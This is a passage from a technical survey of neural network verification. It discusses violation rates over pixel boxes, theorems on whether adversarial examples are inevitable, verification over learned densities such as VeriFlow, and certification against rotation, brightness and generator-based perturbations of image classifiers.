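The strongest argument in favour concerns chance failures at rates relevant to safety standards. For a linear bound with equal weights on a CIFAR-10 box, an ordinary proof of V = 0 needs b to exceed the largest possible drop, ε‖a‖₁. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees a V below 9 × 10^−14, the figure for the fleet of cars, once b reaches 14% of that drop. If the bound stayed equally tight, a verifier could therefore certify this rate in a box seven times as wide as the one in which it can prove that there are no violations, or 50 times as wide for a 224 by 224 image. Plain sampling could not confirm such a rate in any reasonable time, and multilevel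 splitting would give no guarantee.

The relaxations behind the bound loosen as the region grows and as layers are added. PROVEN, which relies on a single linear bound, decided only 3% of the problems on the largest convolutional network above, with noise of 0.04 grey levels. Splitting the region tightens the bound, but the verifier then needs the volumes of polytopes in thousands of dimensions, and both BaB-prob and PREMAP2 estimate these by sampling. Sampling can't confirm the tiny violation rates that made a proof attractive. Somebody may find a way to bound these volumes analytically, piece by piece, which would remove the need for sampling.

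The noise model is a harder problem. Even a slight correlation between colour values can raise the failure rate enormously, so a proof of 9 × 10^−14 under independent noise is useless to an engineer who doesn't know the correlations precisely. Nobody knows them precisely for cameras in traffic. A proof that V is zero in some ball needs no noise model, and it also holds against an attacker. For a whole image, verifier time is better used to enlarge the ball in which V is provably zero, while random draws from the system's own noise cover everything outside it.

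## Do uniformly drawn inputs say anything about real images?

A violation rate for images can cover the whole pixel cube, which contains every possible image of a given size, or a small ball around a single photograph. A uniform draw from the cube is noise, and a uniform draw from the ball is the photograph with noise added. A camera would hardly ever produce either, so it isn't obvious that failures on such inputs matter when the network is in use.

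### The whole pixel cube

In a photograph, neighbouring pixels usually have similar values. In a uniform draw they are independent, and two independent values differ by less than a tenth of the pixel range only 19% of the time. A CIFAR-10 image can be split into 1,536 separate pairs of neighbouring values. The chance that even half of these pairs are this close in a uniform draw is below 1 in 10^161, so uniform sampling from the cube will in practice never produce a photograph.

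The violation rate V over the cube therefore measures how often the network fails on noise. A network could fail on 90% of the cube without failing on any photograph, and V could be far too small to measure even if the network failed on every photograph of a cat.

Yes-or-no verification over the whole cube has the same problem. In *VeriFlow*, Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner (2024) trained a small classifier on handwritten digits shrunk to 10 by 10 pixels. They used a verifier to check whether the classifier's score for 7 is always well ahead of the other scores when it answers 7. The verifier returned an image of pure noise that the classifier labelled 7 with too small a lead. The counterexample is genuine, but an engineer can learn almost nothing from it about how the classifier handles handwriting.

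Measuring V over the whole cube makes sense when we know the right output for noise. For example, a face-recognition lock should reject random patterns, so V over the cube is the chance that a uniformly random pattern opens it. Most classifiers have no right output for noise, because it belongs to none of their classes.

### A ball around a photograph

When the radius is small, the correct label is clear, because a photograph of a cat with faint noise is still a photograph of a cat. But the noise moves the image away from the data manifold, the curved, much lower-dimensional surface near which real images are thought to lie. If the manifold has dimension k, moving along it might turn the cat's head or change the light, while the other d − k directions lead off it.

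In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) argue that adversarial examples are so common largely because of high codimension, the difference d − k between the input dimension d and the data manifold's dimension k. On average, a fraction k/d of a random perturbation's squared length lies along the manifold. If k were 30 for CIFAR-10, that fraction would be about 1%, so nearly all of a uniformly drawn perturbation's squared length would be off the manifold.

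To resist every change of length up to ε, a classifier has to be right throughout a tube of radius ε around the manifold. The tube has the full dimension d, even though the manifold has fewer dimensions. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell proved that the share of the tube covered by balls around a fixed number of data points shrinks to zero as the codimension grows. If the manifold is a flat two-dimensional sheet and the data points form a grid just fine enough for the balls to cover the sheet, the formula they proved limits this share to π/d, or 0.1% at d = 3,072. A tester who measures V in balls around test images therefore samples very little of the space near the data, even if the test images represent the data well.

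They also trained networks to distinguish two concentric circles placed in spaces of increasing dimension. On average, the networks became steadily easier to attack as the codimension rose. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training point, was almost perfect on the same adversarial examples, because moving an input perpendicular to the plane of the circles adds the same amount to its squared distance from every training point, so the closest one stays the closest. High codimension gives an attacker more directions in which to move an input off the data, but whether those moves cause errors depends on the classifier.

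Khoury and Hadfield-Menell then measured the angle between a one-step gradient attack and the directions that lead straight off the manifold, and concluded that the two are well aligned. This is strong evidence at low codimension and none at high codimension, where a random direction would be aligned too:

| Codimension | Attacks within 10° of straight off | Random directions within 10° |
|---|---|---|
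| 1 | 88% | 11% |
| 10 | 97% | 41% |
| 100 | 96% | 92% |
| 500 | 93% | 99.99% |

### Do failures off the manifold matter?

One view is that they don't, because such inputs never occur in nature. On this view, a network that is right on every real photograph is a good network, and V in a ball around a photograph measures errors that will never happen.

The opposite view is that off-manifold inputs matter because attackers and sensors both produce them. *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn et al., 2023), a survey of 77 papers on how data affect robustness, reports that adversarial examples commonly turn up in low-density regions of the data. An attacker has no reason to avoid images that would never occur naturally. Cameras also add some noise to every pixel, so real photographs spread a little in all d directions, and a ball about as wide as the sensor noise contains fairly realistic images.

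Failures on inputs outside the data distribution seem not to matter when the inputs are drawn from the whole cube, but they do seem to matter in small balls around real images. Some adversarial examples also lie within the data distribution. In the concentric-spheres experiment of Gilmer and colleagues, the attack found errors without leaving the sphere that the data came from.

### A theorem for spread-out data

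If real images did fill the cube fairly evenly, volume would say a great deal about them. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, proved a theorem for this case. Suppose that inputs of some class lie in the unit cube, with a density at most U times that of the uniform distribution, and that the classifier assigns at most half of the cube to this class. (At most one class can break the second condition.) Then a random input from the class is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within Euclidean distance ε, with probability at least

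1 − U × exp(−πε²) / (2πε)

The published theorem has 2π instead of π in the exponent, a misprint that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues corrected.

The proof uses the fact that the inputs the classifier puts in other classes fill at least half of the cube. The isoperimetric argument for noise then implies that the points farther than ε from all of these inputs fill at most exp(−πε²)/(2πε) of the cube. The probability that an input drawn from the class is one of these safe points is therefore at most U times that fraction.

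For data spread evenly over the cube, U is 1. The theorem then guarantees that, in any dimension, at least 99.3% of inputs are either misclassified or have an adversarial example within ε = 1. That distance is small compared with the roughly 23 between two random points in the CIFAR-10 cube.

But U can grow exponentially with d. Suppose that the images of a class are spread evenly over a smaller cube that covers half the range of each colour value. This cube has 1/2^d of the full cube's volume, so U is 2^d, or about 10^925 for CIFAR-10. The bound is then below zero, and so guarantees nothing, until ε reaches 26, where exp(−πε²) is small enough to cancel U. Two images of this class are typically only 11 apart. In general, if U is e^(λd) with λ > 0, the theorem guarantees nothing for ε below about √(λd/π). This threshold grows as fast as the diagonal of the full cube.

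U also limits how much we can learn about errors in use from the violation rate V over the cube, because U replaces K in the bound K × V on the true probability of error. In the example, V would have to be below 10^−925 for the bound to be informative about the class.

Shafahi and colleagues discuss data on a manifold, where the density is infinite and the theorem does not apply. Adding a little uniform noise to every image makes the density finite, so the theorem applies to the noisy images, but the density is still enormous if the noise is faint.

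They also doubt that dimension is the cause. In a thought experiment, they enlarge each MNIST digit by replacing every pixel with a b by b block of identical pixels. Any classifier for small digits can handle large ones by averaging each block first, and any classifier for large digits can handle small ones by enlarging them. So the best achievable robustness is the same at every size if the allowed Euclidean change grows in proportion to b. Ordinary training still produced networks that were much easier to fool on the enlarged digits, which they attribute to weak training.

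A second comparison held the dimension nearly fixed. Digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels have 3,136 input dimensions, about as many as CIFAR-10 images, but the CIFAR-10 classifiers were far easier to attack, with or without adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues suggest that photographs vary in more complicated ways than digits, which lowers U and tightens the theorem's limit on robustness.

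### Classes that fill almost no volume

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, turned the question round and asked what the data must look like if a robust classifier exists. Scale the data to fit in a ball of radius 1. Suppose that some classifier has a robust error of at most δ, meaning that at most a share δ of inputs are misclassified or can be after a Euclidean change of up to ε. They proved that at least one class must then place a share 1 − δ of its probability in a set with volume at most

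C × e^(−εd)

where C is the volume that the classifier assigns to the class. They call such a class concentrated. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues prefer "localized", which avoids confusion with concentration of measure, nearly the opposite idea.

The reason is a fact about widening sets, the Brunn–Minkowski inequality. Let R be the region that the classifier assigns to the class, and S the part of R more than ε from its edge. Widening S by ε keeps it inside R. The inequality says that widening a set by ε raises the d-th root of its volume by at least ε times the d-th root of the unit ball's volume. Since R fits inside the unit ball, the d-th root of S's volume is at most 1 − ε times that of R, and

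vol(S) ≤ (1 − ε)^d × vol(R) ≤ e^(−εd) × vol(R)

Localization is necessary for a robust classifier to exist but not sufficient, because two classes could occupy the same tiny set. Pal and colleagues therefore add a separation condition. A robust classifier exists if each class has its own small set and little of that class's probability lies within 2ε of the other classes' sets. The classifier outputs class k everywhere within ε of class k's set.

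They construct an example on the surface of a ball. One class is concentrated within 0.1 of a single point, and the other is spread evenly over the rest of the surface. The concentrated class has unbounded density, so the sphere version of the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues does not apply to it, and a single flat cut separates the classes robustly. Both results are correct, since they cover different kinds of data.

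### The same images at several resolutions

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues (June 2026) examined which kind photographs are, using the three collections they had shrunk to several sizes: 4,500 photographs of vegetable seeds, 15,000 photographs of food, and 17,411 AI-generated pictures, for which the task was to name the generator.

To estimate the volume of a class, they rotated the coordinate axes to follow the directions in which its images vary most, then measured the smallest box along those axes that contained every image. They wrote the box's volume as e^(−λd), where d is the dimension, so the volume shrinks exponentially with d if λ stays at a fixed positive value. They found that λ was positive for every class and rose with the resolution, so the volume may shrink faster than exponentially.

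For the attacks, they trained 192 networks, covering four architectures, four training or defence methods, four resolutions and the three collections. They measured the smallest change that fooled a network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. The last two columns show this change for the most robust network at each size, expressed as the typical (root-mean-square) change in a colour value.

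| Collection | λ at 32 × 32 | λ at 96 × 96 | Grey levels needed at 64 × 64 | Grey levels needed at 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds | 0.80 | 2.91 | 6.6 | 1.7 |
| Food | 0.82 | 2.27 | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| AI-generated | 1.28 | 2.70 | 2.2 | 0.45 |

With these values of λ, the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues gives no useful guarantee. For the seeds, it guarantees an adversarial example only if the attacker may change colour values by a large amount, typically 129 grey levels at 32 by 32 pixels and 245 at 96 by 96. Real attacks needed fewer than 7 grey levels. By contrast, the volume condition of Pal and colleagues holds easily. If perturbed images stay within the cube, robustness to a Euclidean change of 1 at 32 by 32 requires a λ of only about 0.08.

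The estimates of λ are rough. The seed collection has only 300 photographs per class, so to have enough points for a box, the team made 100 altered copies of each by flipping, rotating, cropping and other changes. The box describes the spread of these copies, which may be narrower than the spread of all possible seed photographs. At 96 by 96, the sample is also barely larger than the dimension, which makes the box too thin. If the samples were independent and normally distributed, this would add about 0.4 to λ, compared with 0.03 at 32 by 32, so it can't account for the whole increase.

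Most of the shrinkage has little to do with classes, since the box around the entire seed collection has a λ of 2.31 at 96 by 96, compared with 2.91 for the average class. All photographs are smooth at fine scales, and that alone removes nearly all of the cube's volume. The separation that Pal and colleagues require is a different condition, which Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider generally intractable to check for real images.

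So the theorems allow robust classifiers for such images, yet the trained networks became easier to fool as resolution increased. That result depends on how distortion is measured. The attacker's total Euclidean change for the seeds grew from 2.9 at 64 by 64 to 4.6 at 400 by 400, but the images became 6.25 times as wide. If the extra pixels had only repeated the old ones, fooling the best classifier would have required a change 6.25 times as large.

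Shafahi and colleagues' block-averaging argument suggests that the problem lies partly in the networks. A classifier for 256 by 256 images could average each 4 by 4 block and pass the result to the network for 64 by 64 images. Averaging never increases the typical change per value, so an attacker would still need about 6.6 grey levels on the seeds, compared with 2.2 against the most robust network trained at 256 by 256. The comparison is approximate because the team shrank its images by interpolation instead of block averages. Averaging would also lose fine detail, and the low-resolution networks were usually less accurate on clean images.

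The number of inputs to the network isn't the whole explanation either. One of the four architectures resizes every picture to 224 by 224 and passes it to CLIP, a pre-trained image encoder. The encoder therefore always receives the same number of inputs, but without any defence the mean squared change needed still fell by a factor of 10 for the seeds, 6.5 for food and 26 for the AI-generated pictures. It remains unexplained why training on finer images yields networks that rely on such fragile detail when more robust networks are available.

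### Weighting volume by a learned density

If uniform draws don't represent real images, one option is to replace the uniform distribution with a model of the data. The violation rate is then the probability that an input drawn from the data model violates the property, as in Webb and colleagues' 2018 definition. This probability can be estimated by sampling from an image generator, but proving anything about it is harder because the verifier has to handle the density model as well as the network.

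VeriFlow is a density model designed for verifiers. In the 2026 version, Abu Zaid and colleagues build it as a flow, an invertible network F that turns a list z of d random numbers into an image x. The main building block splits the numbers into two groups, a and b, and leaves a unchanged while replacing b with

b + g(a)

where g is an ordinary network with max(z, 0) units. Subtracting g(a) undoes the step. Each step is made of linear pieces, which is the kind of function that verifiers handle best, and none of them changes volumes. Between these steps the flow applies invertible linear maps, which multiply all volumes by the same constant.

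The density of an image x is therefore a constant times the density of the z that produces it. If one image is denser than another, so is its z. The densest part of the data space is then exactly the image under F of the densest part of the space of z, which is easy to describe if the distribution of z is simple. In VeriFlow's simplest case, the density of z depends only on

|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |z_d|

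and falls as this sum grows. The region where the density exceeds a threshold is the set where the sum is below some radius r, and a verifier can express that with linear constraints. It then joins F and the classifier into a single network and checks the property for every z in the region.

### Why the densest region can be nearly empty

Choosing the radius by setting a high density threshold fails in high dimensions, because a proof that covers only the densest inputs could miss almost every input that occurs. For example, the density of a standard normal distribution in 784 dimensions, the size of an MNIST image, is about 10^170 times as high at the centre as at the typical distance of 28. Yet the ball of radius 25 around the centre contains only about 8 in a million draws, because it has so little volume.

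VeriFlow therefore lets the user pick a probability q and sets the radius r so that the sum is below r with probability q. If the zᵢ follow Laplace distributions of scale 1, a radius of 720 contains 1% of draws and a radius of 851 contains 99%. The larger region is 18% wider but has more than 10^56 times the volume.

How useful a proof is depends on the choice of q. In their 2024 experiments on small images of digits, Abu Zaid and colleagues restricted the search to the densest 1% of the model's digits. The verifier's counterexamples then looked like a 7 and an 8 instead of noise, which makes them much more useful for finding a classifier's weaknesses. But a proof over that region would have left out the other 99%.

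### Testing the density model

The stated probability is correct for images drawn from the model. To check whether it also holds for real images, Abu Zaid and colleagues run real images backwards through the flow and compare the resulting z with the intended distribution.

One test compares the real and intended distributions of the size of z, measured by the sum above. For the digit 0, the largest gap between the cumulative distributions was 3.75 percentage points, which is consistent with chance (p = 0.152). Other digits gave similar results, though not all passed. If the gap is moderate, adjusting the radius can make the region contain the desired share of held-out images.

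The other tests check whether z points in all directions equally often, and the model failed them. Only about half of the 784 coordinates were positive as often as negative, allowing for chance, and a test of the directions as a whole decisively rejected the model. Abu Zaid and colleagues conclude that the regions contain about the right share of real digits but probably also many inputs that are not digits.

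A proof remains valid if the region is too large, because a property that holds throughout the region also holds for the real digits inside it. But a violation rate weighted by the model's density can be much too low for real digits. Suppose ten of the coordinates are always positive for real digits, while the model independently makes each one negative half the time. The real digits then lie in a region with 1/1,024 of the model's probability, and a set of violations in that region can be up to 1,024 times as likely among real digits as it is under the model.

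### One proof for many images

In the main experiment, the verifier had to prove that the classifier gives the same answer for every typical image of the digit 0 that the flow can produce, and for every image within ε of one. One run took 3.7 seconds. This was faster than verifying images one at a time once there were more than about 160 to 170 of them, depending on the tool, and the MNIST test set has about 1,000 images of each digit. When the network wasn't robust, the single run was faster after 7 to 23 images.

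The result is promising, but the scale is small. The classifier had two layers and 91% accuracy. The successful proof used a radius of 0.001, about a quarter of a grey level, which is smaller than the distance between any two different 8-bit images. The verifier also behaved erratically when it had to combine several networks, so Abu Zaid and colleagues replaced the intended region with a small box containing less than 1% of it. They acknowledge that the run times may be optimistic. They also trained flows on CIFAR-10, but a flow there has 3,072 inputs, and the input region is hard to search. In the 2024 version, one verifier reached a 200-second time limit on a region of 10-by-10 digits that a less precise tool handled in 20 milliseconds.

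### How far can a proof over a learned distribution be trusted?

A proof over the region with probability q does not cover the remaining 1 − q, so the probability of error in use can be as high as the share of real inputs outside the region. That share can only be estimated from real images. If all 1,000 test zeros fall inside, it is below 0.3% with 95% confidence. The fleet of a million cars needed an error rate of about 10^−13 per frame, and no density model calibrated on a few thousand images can establish a rate that low.

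Running the classifier on the 1,000 test zeros and finding no errors would also show that its error rate is below 0.3%. As Abu Zaid and colleagues point out, the proof covers infinitely many variants of the test images as well as the images themselves. That is valuable against an attacker, who might search among those variants, but it adds little to an estimate of the average error.

Weighting inputs by density alone would remove most of the protection against attackers, because it gives almost no weight to the low-density regions where Xiong and colleagues report that adversarial examples commonly lie. VeriFlow's robustness property avoids this by also requiring the right answer on every image within ε of a typical one, however unlikely the nearby image is.

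A learned density solves part of the problem with units. The probability that an image violates a property is the same whether brightness is stored on a curved scale or in proportion to the amount of light, while the uniform volume of violating images changes with the scale. The region where the learned density is highest still depends on the scale, because stretching one part of the range lowers the density there. Two teams using different scales could therefore verify "the most typical 99%" of the same photographs and cover different images.

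## What changes when volume is measured over rotation, brightness or other image parameters?

Taking one photograph and varying a few things that also vary in the world, such as the camera's tilt or the light, is easier than learning a density that describes every realistic image. A semantic perturbation is a map T that takes an image x and a short list of numbers θ, the semantic parameters, and returns a changed image T(x, θ). If the map rotates and brightens the image, θ contains an angle and a brightness shift. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) builds such maps by moving the points of the image, interpolating between pixels, and scaling or shifting the brightness.

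### No volume in pixel space

If θ has k entries, the images T(x, θ) form a surface of at most k dimensions inside the d-dimensional pixel space. To find its volume, cut the range of θ into N^k small boxes. As long as the image changes by a limited amount per unit of θ, the images from one small box fit in a ball with radius proportional to 1/N and volume proportional to 1/N^d. All the balls together have a volume proportional to

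N^(k−d)

which shrinks to zero as N grows, whenever k is below d. With two parameters and 3,072 inputs, doubling N divides the total by 2^3070, so the surface has no volume at all.

A uniform draw from a pixel region therefore has probability zero of being a rotated or brightened copy of x. The network could fail on every such copy, and the violation rate V would give those copies no weight. (The small neighbourhood around each failure does have positive volume, but it can be as tiny as in the half-space examples.)

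Most of the transformed copies lie outside the usual ball, which has a radius of 8 grey levels. Brightening an image by 20% of the pixel scale, for example, moves every value by 51 grey levels. A ball of radius 51 would contain the brightened copy, but a uniform draw from it typically changes the mean brightness of a CIFAR-10 image by only half a grey level. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) write in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* that such a ball also contains so many other images that bounds over it are too loose to prove robustness.

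### A rate over two parameters

The remedy is to measure volume in the parameters. If Θ is the box of allowed settings, the rate is

V = vol{θ in Θ : the property fails at T(x, θ)} / vol(Θ)

The map and the network together act as one function with k inputs, so this is an ordinary violation rate in k dimensions.

Let Θ contain rotations r of up to 30° either way and brightness shifts b of up to 20% either way. Suppose the network fails when

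r − 1.5b > 45

with r in degrees clockwise and b in percent. At the darkest setting it fails beyond 15°, and at 30° it fails once the picture is more than 10% darker. The failing region is a triangle in one corner with area ½ × 15 × 10 = 75, out of 60 × 40 = 2,400, so V is 3.1%.

An engineer can plot this triangle, which would be impossible for a violating set in 3,072 dimensions. The plot shows that the network handles any tilt at normal brightness and any darkening of an upright picture, but fails on dark pictures tilted far clockwise. That suggests which images to add to the training data.

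The location of the failing region matters as much as its size. Suppose another network fails at every brightness when the tilt is between 2° and 3.875°, so its V is also 3.1%. If real tilts and brightness shifts follow independent normal distributions with standard deviations of 5° and 8%, the network with the triangle fails on about 4 in a million of the settings that fall inside the box, and the other network fails on 12.5%.

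Even so, V now limits the real failure rate. No part of the box is more than about K = 10 times as likely under these normal distributions as under the uniform one, so the failure rate is at most K × V, or about 30%. This bound is loose, but K was 10^925 for images spread over half the range of each colour value.

Random sampling also comes much closer to matching deliberate attacks. The box first touches the triangle when both ranges are three quarters of their original width. At twice that size, V is 12.5%, compared with about 10^−547 for the equal-weight CIFAR-10 classifier. A failing patch of only 1° by 1% fills 1/2,400 of the box, so 10,000 random settings would miss it less than 2% of the time, though they could still miss thinner regions.

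Experiments on ordinary networks mostly agree. *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) compared random settings with attacks that search for the worst one. With rotations of up to 30°, 21.6% of CIFAR-10 images survived the random settings and 21.4% survived the stronger attack, compared with 40.0% and 37.0% on ImageNet. The gap was wider for contrast and brightness changes of up to 40% on CIFAR-10, at 21.0% against 9.6%. For pixel noise, by contrast, Wang and colleagues found that PGD changed more than a hundred times as many answers as uniform draws did.

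### Bounding a rotation

Brightness changes are easy to verify because each new pixel value is the old value plus a constant b. Rotations are harder because each new pixel value has to be estimated from several old ones. The computer finds where the pixel's centre was in the original image, which is usually between four pixels, and averages those four, giving closer pixels more weight. As the angle changes, that position moves along an arc across light and dark areas. In an example from Durand and colleagues, one pixel of a traffic-sign picture goes from black to white to grey as the camera turns by 10°.

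An early paper, *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* (2019), added layers before the network to compute the transformed image from a hue, brightness, contrast or rotation parameter. Existing ℓp verifiers could then handle the combined network. The bounds for rotation are loose because the verifier bounds each sine, cosine and maximum in these layers separately.

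DeepG, another verifier from 2019, bounds each pixel's whole curve at once. It samples some angles and fits a straight line just below the sampled pixel values. The curve may dip under the line between samples, so DeepG computes a limit on how fast the gap between the curve and the line can change, and lowers the line enough to stay below the curve. If the gap can change by at most 0.2 per degree and the samples are 0.1° apart, lowering the line by 0.01 is enough. A second line bounds the curve from above.

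Short ranges of angles give tighter lines, so verifiers also split the range. *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) replaced DeepG's iterative steps with formulas that a graphics processor can evaluate for all pixels at once. For 100 MNIST digits rotated by up to 30° either way, its tool, Super-DeepG, proved that the network classifies 86% correctly at every angle when the range is split into 6° pieces, and 98% with 1° pieces.

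| Rotation range, pieces of 1° | Correct when upright | Proved correct at every angle | DeepG, seconds per image | Super-DeepG, seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ±30° | 98% | 98% | 211 | 0.4 |
| CIFAR-10, ±10° | 74% | 65% | 2,390 | 7.6 |

On TinyImageNet, a harder set of small photographs, it proved 18% correct over ±5° for a network without any training against rotation.

The verifier in *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (2022) bounds each pixel with two constants instead of sloping lines. It processes each piece very quickly but needs far more pieces. On a CIFAR-10 network trained for this method, it needed pieces of 0.0002° to reach 63%, which Super-DeepG matched with pieces of 0.0125°. On a network without such training, it reached only 23%, however small the pieces.

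Splitting also gives a sound bound on V, although these papers report only whether an image passes. In the triangle example, the box can be cut into 2,400 cells of 1° by 1%. Assume the verifier decides every cell that lies wholly on one side of the boundary. The triangle contains 65 whole cells and its sloping edge crosses another 20, so V is between 65/2,400 (2.7%) and 85/2,400 (3.5%). Halving the side of each cell halves the gap between these bounds. This method adds up areas and so avoids sampling, which was the obstacle for polytopes in thousands of dimensions.

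This works only when there are few parameters. With fifty pieces per parameter, two parameters give 2,500 cells, and the six that describe a moving camera (three angles and three shifts) give about 16 billion.

Durand and colleagues varied the six parameters of camera position and orientation one at a time for roughly flat scenes, such as a road sign or a runway, where a formula called a homography gives the new view from the old one. They could verify 76% of 100 MNIST images when the camera turned sideways by up to 1°, 25% at 5° and 0% at 10°. For a classifier that predicts whether a runway is visible, they verified 16% of test images under shifts of 10 cm and 1% under rotations of 1°.

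An image can fail verification without having a violation. The lines bound each pixel separately, so the verifier must also handle combinations of pixel values that no camera position produces, and the bounds get looser as the range grows. The fall from 76% to 0% therefore reflects both fragile networks and loose bounds. Durand and colleagues say the usual remedy is to split the range. The results also depend on how the software fills the strip that comes into view when the camera turns. On CIFAR-10, with turns of up to 2.5°, they verified 34% of images when the strip was black and 42% when it mirrored the picture.

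### Certificates from samples

TSS extends randomized smoothing, the majority vote over noisy copies, to semantic parameters. For brightness and contrast, it adds the noise to those parameters instead of the pixels. If a share μ of the noisy copies gets another class, the formula −σΦ⁻¹(μ) gives a radius in brightness, which doesn't shrink as the number of pixels grows. With a σ of 40%, no brightness shift of up to 40% changes the vote if μ is at most 16%.

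Rotations need an indirect method, because rotating an image twice with interpolation does not give the same result as rotating it once by the total angle. TSS samples many angles, bounds how far the image can move in pixel space between neighbouring angles, and uses smoothing with ordinary pixel noise to certify robustness over that distance.

| Range | Correct at every setting, certified (TSS) | Ordinary network, correct under attack |
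|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, contrast and brightness ±40% | 82.4% | 9.6% |
| ImageNet, contrast and brightness ±40% | 61.4% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation ±30° | 63.6% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet, rotation ±30° | 30.4% | 37.0% |
| ImageNet, rotation ±30° and brightness ±20% | 26.8% | 21.2% |

The last row uses the same box as the triangle example. Adding brightness to rotation lowers the certified classifier's accuracy by 3.6 points and the ordinary network's by 15.8. For rotation alone, the ordinary network's accuracy under attack is higher than the accuracy TSS can guarantee, partly because smoothing lowers accuracy on upright ImageNet pictures to 46.2%. Certifying each ImageNet image took 200 to 2,000 seconds.

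TSS answers a yes-or-no question about a modified classifier. Pautov, Tursynbek and colleagues (2021), in *CC-Cert*, bound the violation rate of the original network, for settings drawn at random from the parameter range. For each random setting they record Z, the largest change in any class probability. The answer can't change while Z is below d, half the gap between the two most probable classes. The same exponential step that leads to Hoeffding's inequality gives

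V ≤ (average of e^(tZ)) / e^(td)

for any positive t. They estimate the average from 200 settings, repeat this 30 times, and keep the largest result with a small safety factor.

On 500 CIFAR-10 images with rotations of up to 10°, they report a V below 10^−10 for 64.6% of images. Testing 6,000 settings per image doesn't justify such a strong conclusion. If the network fails only in a band 0.001° wide, 6,000 draws miss the band about three times in four, and the bound can then be far below the true rate of 1 in 20,000. The theorem excludes such cases by assuming that the variation in e^(tZ) is not much larger than its average. A rare large failure violates this assumption. Without it, 6,000 draws with no failure show only that V is below about 0.05%, at 95% confidence. The problem may also affect their own results for scaling combined with brightness, where 10.4% of images had a certified V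 below 10^−10 but only 10.2% were correct on a coarse grid of settings.

### Changes in combination

In the grid tests, changing two image parameters together made the network fail on many more images than changing either alone. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network stayed correct on 58.4% of images under brightness shifts of up to 40% and on 91.6% under contrast changes of up to 40%, but on none when both changed together. It stayed correct on 73.4% under rotations of up to 10°, but on 22.6% when brightness changed too.

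Some of these combinations are unfair tests. If a camera raises contrast by 40% and then brightness by 40%, every value above 43% of the scale becomes pure white. Lowering both by 40% turns everything below 67% black. A person might not recognise such a picture either, so V would include failures that aren't the network's fault. Li, Rimanic and colleagues preserved the detail by leaving values beyond black and white unchanged, but a real sensor can't record such values.

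Interpolation causes a subtler interaction. When a pixel's source point moves sideways by a small distance t, its value changes by

st + c|t|/2

where s is the average slope of the image there and c measures how sharply the slope changes. If a rotation moves the point right by t and a shift of the whole image moves it left by t, it stays where it was and nothing changes. Adding the two separate effects would instead predict a change of c|t|.

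*Tangent incompleteness under coupled image transformations* (Bounja and Sakat, 2026) shows that no sum of one-parameter functions can in general repair this error, however well each function fits its own parameter. A search on CIFAR-10 found 51 label changes using a formula for the joint effect and 41 using a formula built from the separate effects. When predicting whether a label would change on 256 ImageNet-style photographs, the joint formula cut the error from 11.97% to 10.23%. Measuring the network's response in each joint direction did slightly better (10.00%) but took more computation. These gains are modest, but they are a reason to sample the whole box instead of testing each parameter alone, which would find no violation in the triangle example.

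### Parameters from an image generator

Changes such as snow, ageing or a turned head have no simple formula, but a generative model can supply one. It turns a short list of numbers, the latent variables, into a realistic image, and moving along some directions in this latent space changes one visible feature. Yuan, Wang and Su (2023), in *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks*, use this to verify robustness to changes in weather and artistic style, and to edits such as closing the eyes. They require that different features correspond to perpendicular directions, so that one changes without the others, and that each feature changes continuously. All versions of an image under one such change then lie on one line segment in latent space, which a verifier can trace through the network exactly.

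Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020), in *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, used such segments to bound violation rates. A straight path stays straight through a layer until some hidden unit switches between its zero and linear parts, so their tool, ApproxLine, cuts the path at each switch. It records each piece's share of the original length and, at the output, adds up the shares of the pieces that satisfy the property. To limit the number of pieces, it replaces runs of short ones with boxes, which loosens the result slightly.

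One study used a generator to move a face towards "moustache" and tested which of 40 attributes a detector kept unchanged. It proved that 30, including "bald" and "young", stayed the same along the whole path. The answer for "no beard" stayed the same on between 83.522% and 83.528% of the path, so V is known to within 0.006 percentage points, with no sampling error. The generator and detector together had nearly 100,000 units. Ordinary linear relaxation fails on such paths because any convex region around them also contains pixel-by-pixel averages of different faces.

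The meaning of this V is less clear. If the generated moustache looks like a beard, the detector is right to change its answer and the generator is at fault. Mirman and colleagues say that the result tests the detector if we trust the generator, and vice versa. If we trust neither, it shows only whether the two agree.

A benchmark in the 2026 verification contest has the same limitation. According to Ladner and colleagues, its generator draws the view from a car with another vehicle at a requested distance, and a second network estimates that distance from the picture. The property to verify is that the estimate stays close to the requested distance over small ranges of that distance and the latent variables. The two networks were trained as a pair, so a proof shows that they are consistent with each other but gives little evidence about real roads. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification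 of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) verifies driving controllers over regions of a learned latent space and leaves the gap between the decoded images and the originals for later work.

A generator with many latent variables also brings back part of the high-dimensional problem. With 64 normally distributed latent variables, random noise must be about 8 times as long as the shortest deliberate change to cross a flat boundary, compared with 55 times for the 3,072 inputs of CIFAR-10. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) proves that if a generative model approximates the data, no classifier can exceed a certain level of robustness. *Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) combines probability with a worst-case check by requiring that, with probability at least 1 − δ, a random latent draw and every latent point within ε of it produce correctly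 classified images. This definition protects against small latent changes around typical images, provided that the generator's images are realistic.

### Who chooses the box?

A rate over parameters is most meaningful when testers can justify the range and distribution, for example from measurements of how much a camera mount tilts. Otherwise the result depends largely on their choice of range and distribution. In the triangle example, V is 3.1% for the stated ranges, zero if both are half as wide, and 12.5% if both are 1.5 times as wide. V also depends on the units, as it does for pixels. For some images, a wide range changes the correct label, since a 6 turned far enough becomes a 9.

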